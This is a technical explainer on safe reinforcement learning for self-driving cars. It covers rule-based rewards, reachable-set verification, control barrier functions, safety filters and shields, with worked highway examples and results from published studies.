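A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a single number as its reward, and Halder and colleagues point out that a weighted sum cannot, in general, reproduce a strict ranking of rules. Suppose keeping clearance outranks not crossing a solid line. Then 1 cm of missing clearance must be penalised more than 1 m over the line, so clearance needs a weight more than 100 times as large. For 1 mm of missing clearance, the weight must be more than 1,000 times as large, and it keeps growing without limit as the shortfall shrinks.

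Halder and colleagues avoid this by rounding each violation to a limited number of steps. Their planner then joins the rounded values into a single binary number, with the most important rule first. A lower-ranked rule can decide the result only if the trajectories tie on every rule above it. Rounding removes differences smaller than one step.

### Informed Reinforcement Learning

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, used weights, but changed them with the situation. Their rulebook has three LTL rules: G(no_collision) at the top, with G(in_lane) and G(no_out_road) sharing the level below. The rule part of the reward is:

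r_rules = ρ₁·c_col·r_col + ρ₁·ρ₂·l·(c_lane·r_lane + r_road)

Each r on the right is −1 if the trajectory breaks that rule at any point, and 0 otherwise. The variable l is the distance driven in the step, and the c values are adjustable scaling factors. The coefficients ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 1 in normal driving. When the car approaches an obstacle, ρ₂ drops to 0.1, which reduces the penalty for leaving the lane to a tenth of its normal value but doesn't change the penalty for a collision.

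If passing an obstacle requires driving 20 m outside the lane and c_lane is 1, the lane penalty falls from 20 points to 2. The car also earns 60 points for reaching the end of the route in its own lane, or 10 in the wrong lane. It loses points for driving below 10 km/h or above 50 km/h.

Bogdoll and colleagues built 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, 800 of them for training. In each, an object blocks the lane somewhere along an 80 m route, and the car has to cross a solid line to get past. The policy sees a small bird's-eye image and chooses how far to move sideways. A conventional program turns this choice into a smooth trajectory, and a controller follows it. The first 3,000 of the 40,000 training steps were ordinary driving.

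The two baseline algorithms, Rainbow and DreamerV3, chose acceleration and steering directly. Rainbow is an improved form of Q-learning, while DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and uses it for training. Neither could handle the scenarios, and adding the rulebook had no clear effect. DreamerV3 did much better when it chose trajectories instead, and the rulebook then improved its results further. Bogdoll and colleagues describe the completion rates as high, but they report only training curves, which stay below 100%, and no final percentage. In most failures, the car returned to its lane too early.

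The rulebook helped, but only after the change to trajectories had made the task learnable. Its role may have been modest because, with c_lane at 1, even the full 20-point penalty is smaller than the 60 points for finishing. The simulator also gave the program exact information about when an obstacle was near. On a real road, a false detection would lower the penalty for leaving the lane when no obstacle was near.

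Two years later, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, criticised this design for collapsing the ranking into one number. Abouelazm and Bogdoll worked on both papers. In the new method, the network estimates a separate distribution of future reward for each objective, instead of an average. The program starts with the most important objective and discards actions that are clearly worse on it. Actions within a set tolerance count as tied, and the next objective decides between them. Without the tolerance, a negligible gain in clearance could outweigh any amount of progress, and the car might never move. In CARLA, the car collided and left the road less often with this method than with a standard version of the same algorithm.

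### Predicting violations for a motion planner

Rule scores can also guide a conventional planner. Most motion planners plan only a few seconds ahead, so they may start a manoeuvre that is legal now but leads to an unavoidable violation. For example, a car overtaking a long truck may reach a no-overtaking sign with no room to return to its lane.

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses the actions and a critic estimates how much future reward each state will bring. Here the actor is an existing motion planner. Every half second, it generates possible trajectories for the next two seconds, removes those that are physically impossible or cause a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The critic is a neural network that learns from the robustness of the traffic rules.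 The planner subtracts the critic's estimate from the cost, so a trajectory gets a higher cost if it leads to states that tend to result in violations, even if the violation would come after the two seconds.

Huang and colleagues used three rules for German motorways, in this order of priority:

1. Keep a safe distance from the car ahead. After another car cuts in, the controlled car has a set time to restore it.
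2. Stay in the rightmost lane where a sign forbids overtaking.
3. Do not drive faster than the traffic to the left, except when that traffic is congested or moving slowly.

One method trained a separate critic for each rule on 100 scenarios from the highD recordings, with a no-overtaking sign added to each scenario. Combining the critics requires weights, so the method has the same difficulty with strict rankings of the rules as a weighted reward does.

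For a sign at 300 m, the critic's estimates began to fall at about 230 m, while the comparison planner's score fell at 250 m. The critic's estimates also fell earlier in the left lane, where the car needs more time to move over. Part of the difference between the critic and the planner may come from better information, because the critic's input covered 100 m, while the planner could detect the sign only from 50 m away. At 30 m/s, a car whose critic's estimates begin to fall 70 m before the sign reaches it in only 2.3 seconds, less than half the five seconds that a lane change took in Ford's simulation.

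For the safe-distance rule, the critic's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the rewards that followed. Its predictions for the third rule, which depends on many other vehicles, remained unstable. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the comparison planner, but they support this with training statistics and maps of the critic's estimates, and do not report how often either planner broke a rule.

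### Fine-tuning a vision-language-action model

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) report violations. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and text, and outputs driving controls and a written explanation. The researchers first trained their model to imitate an automated expert driver on about 20,000 images from CARLA. They then refined it through reinforcement learning with three checks based on the UK Highway Code: speed suited to the conditions, a safe following distance, and priority for pedestrians and cyclists at crossings and junctions.

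For each image, the model proposes four candidate actions. A simple motion formula predicts where each would take the car, and a second vision-language model lists relevant facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian. A logic program then scores each rule: +1 if the action keeps it, −1 if the action breaks it, and 0 if it does not apply. The reward is:

R = average score of the applicable rules + 0.05 × share of them kept − squared distance from the expert's action

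What counts in training is how each candidate compares with the others in its group. In the simplest of the three variants that Dagda and colleagues tested, named Dr. GRPO, the program subtracts the group's average reward. Here is an invented example with two applicable rules:

| Candidate | Rules kept | Squared distance from expert | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 0.09 | 0.96 | +0.77 |
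| B | 1 of 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.61 |
| D | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.19 |

Training makes A and C more likely and B and D less likely. D does worst even though it copies the expert exactly. This matters because the expert sometimes broke the rules. On icy roads, the model followed the speed rule in 43.6% of cases when it had only imitated the expert, and in 100% after fine-tuning.

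On about 3,600 test images, the overall share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The scores for each rule, averaged over the images to which it applied, show where the improvement came from:

| Rule | Imitation only | After fine-tuning (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Road-user priority | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The fine-tuned model always slowed down when it had to give way, which the imitating model never did. Fine-tuning barely improved following distance. A score of 0.80 still means a violation in about one in ten of the images to which the rule applied.

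Dagda and colleagues also retrained the model with one rule left out each time, and concluded that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. Priority violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the priority rule, but they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule, so the three behaviours do not look very separate.

Fine-tuning brought the model's controls closer to the expert's, and the average steering error fell from 18.7% to 5.4%. Dr. GRPO produced more cautious driving than the other two variants. On straight roads it braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the others, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. Whether this makes the ride worse is unknown, because the reward leaves out comfort and reaching the destination, and the test used recorded images, so the model's actions had no consequences.

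### Fewer violations, but none ruled out

Like a collision penalty, a traffic rule in the reward discourages violations without preventing them. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) compared discouraging violations with preventing them, using simulated ships. Policies that had only received information about the traffic rules still broke them often and collided, even after training. A policy restricted to actions that provably complied never broke the rules or collided. Although this study used ships, the persistent following-distance violations of Dagda and colleagues' model suggest that driving policies have the same problem.

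A policy can also satisfy the formula without serving its purpose. Dagda and colleagues' priority check tests only whether the car begins to slow down. A car that brakes briefly and then drives over the crossing in front of a pedestrian could pass, so the perfect score does not show that the model gives way. The same logic program supplied both the training reward and the test result. If its scene description missed a pedestrian, the priority rule did not apply, and driving on lowered neither the model's reward nor its test score.

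The formula may also be stricter than the law. German law forbids overtaking past the sign, while Huang and colleagues' formula requires driving in the rightmost lane, so a car alone in the left lane would violate it without overtaking anyone.

Better formulas and independent tests can reduce the mismatch between a rule and its purpose, but ruling out violations requires a check while the vehicle is moving. Krasowski and Althoff based their check on the reachable sets of the other ships.

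## How can predicted motion show that a manoeuvre is unsafe?

The laws of motion limit where a vehicle can be a few seconds from now. A car travelling at 25 m/s can't stop within 5 m or jump two lanes sideways. A safeguard can use these limits to calculate another vehicle's reachable set, which contains every position that vehicle could occupy at a given time, and reject any manoeuvre that might bring the controlled car into that set.

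Suppose the leader in the highway scene can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 4 m/s². The table shows the possible distances from the controlled car's present position to the leader's rear bumper.

| Time from now | If the leader brakes fully | If the leader accelerates fully | Controlled car at a steady 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 91 m | 97 m | 30 m |
| 2 s | 104 m | 128 m | 60 m |
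| 3 s | 109 m | 163 m | 90 m |

The leader's possible positions cover 6 m of road after one second and 54 m after three, so predictions further ahead are less useful.

A planner can instead predict only what other drivers will probably do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used predictions to restrict what a policy could try while it learned to cross intersections. But if the safeguard relies on the most likely path and a driver does something else, the cars may still collide. A reachable set covers the unlikely paths too. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a large language model, uses the most likely paths to discard options that would break traffic rules, and reachable sets to rule out collisions.

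Physical limits alone produce very large sets, so researchers also use traffic rules to shrink them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff assume that other vehicles have limited acceleration, that they stay in the lanes open to them without reversing or greatly exceeding the speed limit, and that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the controlled car. Under these assumptions, they guarantee "legal safety", which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

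### The check, step by step

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that there are too many traffic situations to verify in advance, so the car should verify each planned trajectory as it drives. The check has four steps:

1. The program calculates the reachable sets of the surrounding vehicles for each short interval of the next few seconds.
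2. It converts the proposed action into a trajectory and rejects the action if the controlled car's outline would overlap any of these sets.
3. It attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as full braking, to the end of the trajectory and checks that as well.
4. If everything passes, the car carries out the action and stores the fail-safe manoeuvre. If no action passes, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that it stored last time.

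The table shows why the third step is necessary. Keeping speed for three seconds passes the first two steps, because the controlled car is then at 90 m and the leader is at 109 m or beyond. But if the leader has stopped at 109 m, the controlled car is travelling at 30 m/s with only 19 m left, and no car can stop in that distance.

The program therefore requires the trajectory to end in an invariably safe set, which contains states from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely, as long as the assumptions hold. A simple example is the set of positions far enough behind the leader for the car to stop in time, however hard the leader brakes.

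The fourth step makes the safety argument inductive, as *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre. It takes a new action only if another verified fail-safe manoeuvre will be available afterwards, so it always has one.

### The stopping distances in the highway scene

If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25² / (2 × 8) = 39 m, about 109 m ahead of the controlled car's current position. Braking at 6 m/s², the controlled car needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m to stop. That leaves 34 m, which the car covers in about 1.1 seconds at 30 m/s, so it must start braking within that time.

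Suppose the program decides every 0.4 seconds and the leader starts braking now. Keeping speed for the first 0.4 seconds and then braking would stop the controlled car at 12 + 75 = 87 m, so the program allows it. Keeping speed for another 0.4 seconds would move the stopping point to 99 m, which the program also allows. A third interval at the same speed would move it to 111 m, beyond the leader's stopping point, so the program rejects that action. The car instead carries out the stored braking manoeuvre and stops 10 m behind the leader.

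If the leader holds 25 m/s instead, the program accepts the speed until the gap falls below about 48 m, which takes roughly four and a half seconds. The Ford check would have accepted it down to a gap of 30 m.

With only 4 m/s² of braking, the controlled car needs 112.5 m to stop and is already too close. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the stationary leader at about 5 m/s. No safeguard can prevent the collision at this point, but one that had been running all along would have done so by keeping the gap above 73 m.

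These figures assume no response time, unlike the longer RSS distances given earlier.

Designers may also choose a braking rate for the fail-safe manoeuvre that is below the car's physical limit. Gentler braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the program must predict further ahead, where the reachable sets are larger. The car then has to use the manoeuvre more often. *Tackling Occlusions* used 4 m/s² as a compromise in its tests.

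### Lane changes on recorded motorways

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) combines this check with a policy that chooses between staying in lane and changing to the left or right. For each choice, a conventional planner generates possible trajectories up to 2.7 seconds long, and the program adds full braking to the end of each. It then masks the actions that fail the check. If no action passes, a cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance takes over.

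The researchers trained the policies with PPO on the highD motorway recordings. In each scenario of about 12.5 seconds, the policy replaced one recorded car, starting where that car started and aiming for its final position. They tested a plain network and one with a memory of earlier observations.

| Network | Check | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | off | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Plain | on | 0.0% | 75.4% |
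| With memory | off | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| With memory | on | 0.0% | 87.5% |

Neither network caused a collision in training while the check was on. Their average speeds nearly matched those of the human drivers they replaced. Unlike those drivers, the networks never broke the safe-distance rule in the tests.

With the check, the plain network's goal-reaching rate fell by almost 22 percentage points, although Krasowski and colleagues call the rates comparable. Much of this loss seems to come from the check itself and not from its effect on training, because policies trained without the check also reached the goal in only 87% of scenarios once it was switched on. The cars drove especially cautiously in dense traffic, where the predicted sets left little free road.

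The check also slowed training. A step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, because the program had to generate and test trajectories for every action, not just the chosen one. Training with the check needed a third as many steps but still took about 16 times as long.

The study doesn't report how often the check intervened, but the number of lane changes gives an indirect clue. At the start of training, policies changed lanes about five times per scenario without the check and once with it, which suggests that the check blocked many of the early random choices. By the end of training, they changed lanes about once in five scenarios.

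### Crossing an intersection

In a city, the controlled car also has to avoid vehicles that cross its path. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) extended the method to intersections. The policy picks one of 63 manoeuvres, which combine three lane choices, three directions and seven accelerations. The program attaches one of two fail-safe manoeuvres: braking to a standstill at 8 m/s², or accelerating until the car has left the intersection and then braking.

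To pass the first part of the check, the whole trajectory must stay inside the invariably safe braking set. This means the car stays within the speed limit and far enough behind the predicted positions of any vehicle ahead to stop in time. For a lane change, the car must also keep safe distances to the vehicles in the target lane.

The second part concerns the intersection. For each other vehicle, the program finds the conflict zone where a lane open to that vehicle overlaps the controlled car's lane, and calculates the earliest time the vehicle could reach it. The program treats the zone as occupied from then on. A car 20 m from the zone and travelling at 10 m/s takes two seconds to reach it at a steady speed, but only about 1.4 seconds if it accelerates at 8 m/s² up to 60 km/h. The controlled car must therefore clear the zone within 1.4 seconds or wait.

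The tests used a held-out 30% of roughly 5,000 scenarios from inD recordings of three intersections in Aachen. Each entry gives the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its goal, followed by the share in which it caused a collision.

| Checks used | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |
| Lane only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
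| Intersection only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Both | 29.9% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.0% | 28.8% / 0.0% |

Both checks had to be on for the controlled car to cause no collisions in training or testing, but it then missed its goal in more than two thirds of the scenarios. The lane check alone raised the goal-reaching rate at two of the three sites, which Krasowski and colleagues attribute to the policy having fewer and safer actions to choose from. At the third site, Heckstraße, the policy did slightly worse on both measures. Like the motorway study, the paper gives no count of interventions.

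The researchers attribute the low success rate mainly to cautious parameters. The intersection check also ignores traffic signs and lights, so the controlled car may wait for vehicles that ought to give way to it. At a fourth, more complex junction, the car mostly stopped when the check was on and could not reach its goal, so the researchers left that junction out of the study. Krasowski's dissertation, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), warns that an imprecise definition of safety can leave only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an intersection.

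### Whose collisions count?

Both studies leave out collisions that other vehicles caused, partly because counting them would be unfair. A recorded car can't brake when the controlled car slows down in front of it.

However, excluding collisions that the controlled car did not cause can hide a real effect, because a car that often brakes for dangers that never arise may be hit from behind more often. Wang and Althoff report both kinds of collision. When their controlled car received random actions that a safeguard then corrected, it caused no collisions, but other vehicles ran into it in 11.5% of all scenarios. That figure is a poor guide to real roads, where drivers can react, but it shows how much the two counts can differ.

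### Control barrier functions

Some policies output an exact acceleration and steering command instead of choosing from a list of actions. A safety filter can then make a small correction to the command. It can calculate this correction with a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. The state is safe as long as h is zero or more.

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, uses the distance between the two cars' stopping points:

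h = gap + v_f² / (2·b_f) − v_r² / (2·b_r)

v_f and v_r are the speeds of the front and rear cars, and b_f and b_r are their maximum braking rates. Wang sets the two rates equal and assumes zero response time. In the highway scene, where the maximum rates are 8 m/s² for the front car and 6 m/s² for the controlled car behind it, h = 70 + 39 − 75 = 34 m.

The defining condition limits how fast this margin may shrink:

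dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

Here γ is a positive constant, unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning. When h reaches zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so the margin must not shrink further. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore keeps it at zero or above, provided that some available control always satisfies the condition.

In the highway scene, if the leader is braking fully, dh/dt = −30 − 5u, where u is the controlled car's acceleration. The condition then sets an upper limit on u:

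| γ (per second) | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14.4 m/s², so no limit in practice |
| 1 | 0.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 | −2.6 m/s², so the car must brake |

The filter picks the permitted control closest to the one the policy proposed. With γ = 1, it reduces a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² to 0.8 m/s². The acceleration limit falls as the margin h shrinks, reaching −6 m/s², or full braking, at h = 0. A small γ makes the filter brake early and gently, while a large γ makes it intervene later.

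Wang adds further barrier functions for the car behind, the lane edges, the speed limit and tyre grip. On the highD test scenarios, the filtered policy caused no collisions and reached its goal in 93.2% of cases. Without the filter, the policy caused collisions in 3.1% of cases and reached its goal in 83.4%. In the SUMO simulator, where the other cars could react, the filtered policy again caused no collisions but reached its goal in only 68.8% of cases, compared with 88.0% for the unfiltered policy. Training with an extra penalty for corrections raised the filtered policy's rate to 82.4%.

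If another driver cuts in illegally, there may be no control that satisfies every condition. The filter then relaxes the rule for the car behind from keeping a safe distance to avoiding contact. It also lowers γ for conditions the car already violates, because the original setting would require the car to restore its safe distance within 0.04 seconds.

Wang and Althoff later used random actions to compare the barrier method with their own, which uses reachable sets. The barrier method caused more unsafe outcomes as the planning horizon grew from 0.04 to 4 seconds, while theirs caused none at any horizon. They attribute the difference to the methods' predictions. The barrier functions assume that the cars ahead stay in their lanes and brake, which is a reasonable worst case for a fraction of a second but doesn't account for a lane change a second later.

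### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter requires a sequence of controls that keeps the car free of collisions for the whole planning horizon and ends in an invariably safe set. If the policy's own sequence meets both conditions, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter finds the closest sequence that does.

Wang and Althoff's safeguard has this form. Their policy proposes controls for the next two seconds, u_RL, and the filter solves:

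minimise Σ ‖u_k − u_RL,k‖²

The sum covers every step k of the plan. The solution must obey the equations of motion, stay clear of the other vehicles' reachable sets at every step, and end in the invariably safe set. The program solves first for speed and distance along the road, then for sideways movement.

The program repeats the calculation every 0.4 seconds. If it finds no solution, the car continues with the previous plan, which ends in a safe state. If that plan runs out before the program finds a new one, an emergency planner brakes or accelerates as hard as possible to limit the damage.

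The safeguard took an average of 473 milliseconds to run, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans, although the paper describes the guarantees as real-time. Wang and Althoff expect faster code to reduce the run time.

### Backup-based filters

Searching over all possible plans takes time, so a backup-based filter tests only one prepared manoeuvre, such as braking in lane or moving to an emergency lane. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three versions, which differ in when they require this backup manoeuvre to work:

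- Model predictive shielding simulates the policy for one update interval and then the backup. It accepts the policy's control if the whole path is safe and ends in a set where the backup can keep the car safe. Otherwise it starts the backup.
- Gatekeeper simulates several switching times and looks for the longest period for which the car can follow the policy before switching safely to the backup. It accepts the policy's control if that period is longer than zero.
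- A backup control barrier function defines a state as safe if the backup would work starting immediately. It then adjusts the policy's control so that the car stays among such states.

With braking as the backup, all three methods use the same stopping distances in the highway scene. With an update interval of 0.4 seconds, model predictive shielding accepts the current speed because the car would stop at 87 m. Gatekeeper lets the car keep its speed for about 1.1 seconds before it has to brake. The backup barrier function starts from the same 34 m margin as before.

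The methods give different answers when the backup is temporarily blocked but the policy's own path is clear. The filter may then overrule a safe policy because the backup manoeuvre would be unsafe, a problem Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". In their highway test, the car followed a clear lane at 10 m/s, and the backup was to move to an empty lane further across. Another vehicle was moving in the lane between them. The first table column gives the share of time in which the filter did not override the driving controller.

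| Method | Highway | Narrow hallway | Reached the end of the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 60.8% | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 55.3% | no |
| Gatekeeper | 100% | 87.5% | yes |

On the highway, the vehicle changed lanes unnecessarily under the first two methods but stayed in its lane under gatekeeper. In the hallway, a robot had to get past a moving obstacle that filled the hallway's width, with one side pocket as a refuge. The first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. Under gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then went on to the goal.

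Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, if gatekeeper's search includes the same update interval. Their experiments are small, with five runs per scenario and a conventional controller in place of a learned policy. Gatekeeper also needs a long enough search, because with a short horizon or widely spaced switching times it behaves almost like model predictive shielding. In traffic, a longer search requires predicting other vehicles further ahead, and in the highway scene the leader's reachable set already covers 54 m after three seconds. Gatekeeper's advantage may therefore be smaller on a real road than in these tests.

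The same criticism applies to the intersection check, which also tests whether a fail-safe manoeuvre can follow each action. Krasowski and colleagues tested only two such manoeuvres per action to save computing time. Testing more might have let the car through some of the gaps it did not take.

### What the guarantees assume

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated set-based verification in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. They state that safety is guaranteed only for the uncertainties and behaviours in the model. The model includes assumptions about what the car perceives, what other road users do, and how the car itself moves.

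In the urban study, the program received the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and nothing blocked its view. The researchers removed pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings and left out scenarios in which a vehicle suddenly appeared nearby just after the start. On a real road, the program computes no reachable set for a vehicle that the sensors miss, so it may approve a trajectory straight through that vehicle.

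Small measurement errors are easier to handle, because the program can enlarge the sets to cover them. Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 0.1 m in position and 0.1 m/s in speed. Larger errors soon matter. If the controlled car in the highway scene is measured at 30 m/s but is actually travelling at 31 m/s, it needs 5 m more to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

A safeguard can handle limited visibility similarly, by assuming that a stationary vehicle stands just beyond the visible road. A car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² then needs a clear view of at least 112.5 m. If fog cuts the view to 100 m, the car has to slow to about 28 m/s.

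If the assumed limits on other drivers' acceleration are too low, a real car can leave its predicted set, and the safety proof no longer applies. If the limits are too high, the predicted sets fill the road and the controlled car barely moves. Krasowski and colleagues suggest testing the limits against recorded movements. When Wang and Althoff's program detects that a driver has broken one of the assumed rules, it changes the limits for that driver or stops relying on the rule. This makes later predictions more cautious, but it can't restore a gap that an illegal cut-in has already closed.

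The controlled car must also be able to brake as hard as its model assumes. The safe-distance formula in the motorway study uses a braking rate of 11.5 m/s² for every vehicle and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds, so it requires a gap of only 22 m in the highway scene. As with the RSS distance, a gap calculated for dry roads is too short in the rain. If both cars can brake at only 6 m/s², the formula requires about 33 m.

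All these calculations have to finish before the car needs its next action. A shield computed in advance by model checking avoids most of this time pressure, but it requires a traffic model simple enough for a program to examine every state.

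## How is a shield computed from a model of traffic?

A shield is a table that lists the allowed actions in every state of a simplified traffic model. A program computes the table in advance from that model and a safety specification, so the car only has to look up its current state while driving. The table doesn't depend on the policy's neural network, so the same shield works for any policy, including one that has just started to learn.

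### The calculation, step by step

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields from other control software to reinforcement learning. The calculation has four steps:

1. Engineers write a model of the traffic with a finite number of states.
2. They express the safety requirement in temporal logic, for example G(¬collision), which means that a collision never happens.
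3. The program finds the states from which the car can always avoid breaking the requirement.
4. For each of these states, it lists the actions that are certain to lead to another one.

Suppose the traffic ahead in the highway scene has stopped. The model divides the free road into 20 m cells, and the controlled car drives at 0, 10, 20 or 30 m/s. Every two seconds, the car brakes or accelerates by 10 m/s, or keeps its speed. It then moves forward zero to three cells, depending on its new speed.

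The program starts with the collision states. It then removes every state in which all three actions lead to a collision or to a removed state, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. At 30 m/s with 20 m of free road, even a braking car moves 40 m, so the program removes that state in the first round. With 40 m of free road, the car doesn't collide at once, but after braking it is travelling at 20 m/s with no free road. That state has already been removed, so the program removes the 40 m state in the second round. With 60 m, the car can stop in time, so the program keeps the state.

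For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the finished table reads:

| Free road ahead | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 40 m | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| 60 to 100 m | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 120 m or more | allowed | allowed | allowed |

If the car ahead is moving, the calculation becomes a two-player game. The controlled car chooses an action, and the traffic responds in any way the model permits, such as braking fully. The shield allows the action only if every possible response leads to a remaining state.

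This shield is absolute, meaning that it prevents collisions under any traffic behaviour the model allows, however unlikely. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield blocks an action only if some traffic behaviour allowed by the model could then make a violation unavoidable.

When a requirement depends on the past, the program has to track more than the current situation. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that can hold 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. To compute this limit, each state must include the time since the valve last moved, and the resulting game has 602 states.

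In their driving example, a car drives clockwise around a block in a square of 480 by 480 pixels and must not hit a wall. It moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input is on which side a wall is less than 60 pixels away. That is early enough, because a car heading straight for a wall needs about 23 pixels to turn parallel to it. The program computed the shield in two seconds. The car with the shield learned faster and never crashed, while the car without it was still crashing at the end of training. But there was no other traffic, so the example is weak evidence of how well a shield would work on roads.

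### From certainty to a limit on risk

Like the reachable-set check at intersections, an absolute shield can leave the car standing still, for example if the model allows a pedestrian to step into the road at any moment. A probabilistic shield uses the probability of each event and blocks an action only if its risk is above a threshold.

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, assuming that the car behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

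risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min risk(s′, a′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, P is the probability of reaching s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A collision state has a risk of 1. The formula resembles the Bellman equation, with risk in place of reward and a minimum in place of the maximum. The program starts with a risk of 0 everywhere except in collision states, then repeatedly applies the formula to every state and action until the risk values converge.

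Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and each action leads either to one risky state or to a state without risk:

| Action | Probability of the risky state | Risk in that state | Risk of the action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | blocked |
| Keep speed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | allowed |

An absolute shield would block both, because both can end in a collision.

### Turning left at an intersection

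Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, tested a probabilistic shield on a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights. The three scenarios required the controlled car to avoid a pedestrian, another car, or both. It could brake at 4 or 2 m/s², keep its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s². The other car followed simple priority rules with random variations in its acceleration, and the pedestrian walked at about 1 m/s with random variations.

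The specification was ¬collision U goal, meaning no collision until the car has completed the turn. The shield allowed an action only if the probability of achieving this was above 0.9999, again assuming the car behaved as safely as possible afterwards. If no action met the threshold, the car took the safest one. The model used steps of 2 m for position and 2 m/s for vehicle speed. For values between steps, the program took a weighted average of the nearest states.

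Each entry below gives the collision rate in 10,000 simulated turns, followed by the average number of time steps to finish.

| Policy | Pedestrian | Car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05% / 42 | 2.18% / 27 | 3.62% / 42 |
| Learned, with a collision penalty | 0.63% / 23 | 0.20% / 15 | 0.96% / 22 |
| Learned, with the shield | 0.00% / 17 | 0.00% / 22 | 0.00% / 28 |
| Random choice of allowed actions | 0.00% / 77 | 0.00% / 76 | 0.00% / 87 |

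The last row is the clearest evidence that the shield itself prevented the collisions, because a car that picked randomly from the allowed actions never hit anything, though it was very slow. The shielded policy was faster than the hand-written rules in all three scenarios, but slower than the unshielded policy whenever another car was present.

Bouton and colleagues also tried to make the unshielded policy safer by increasing the collision penalty. A penalty of −1.5 produced the safest policy they could get that was no slower than the random policy. With a penalty of −5, the car stayed at its starting position.

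A true collision rate of about one in 3,300 turns could still produce ten thousand turns without a collision, so the test is too small to confirm a limit of one in 10,000. The simulated road users also moved according to the model that Bouton and colleagues used to calculate the risks, so the results don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

### Small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole drive. Suppose the controlled car is tailgating, with a 0.5% chance of a crash every second, and could drop back at any time without risk. The calculated risk of tailgating for one more second is 0.5%, because the calculation assumes that the car then drops back. With a threshold of 1%, the shield allows this, and it does so again every second because the calculation gives the same result. If the policy keeps tailgating for 100 seconds, the probability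 of a crash is about 39%.

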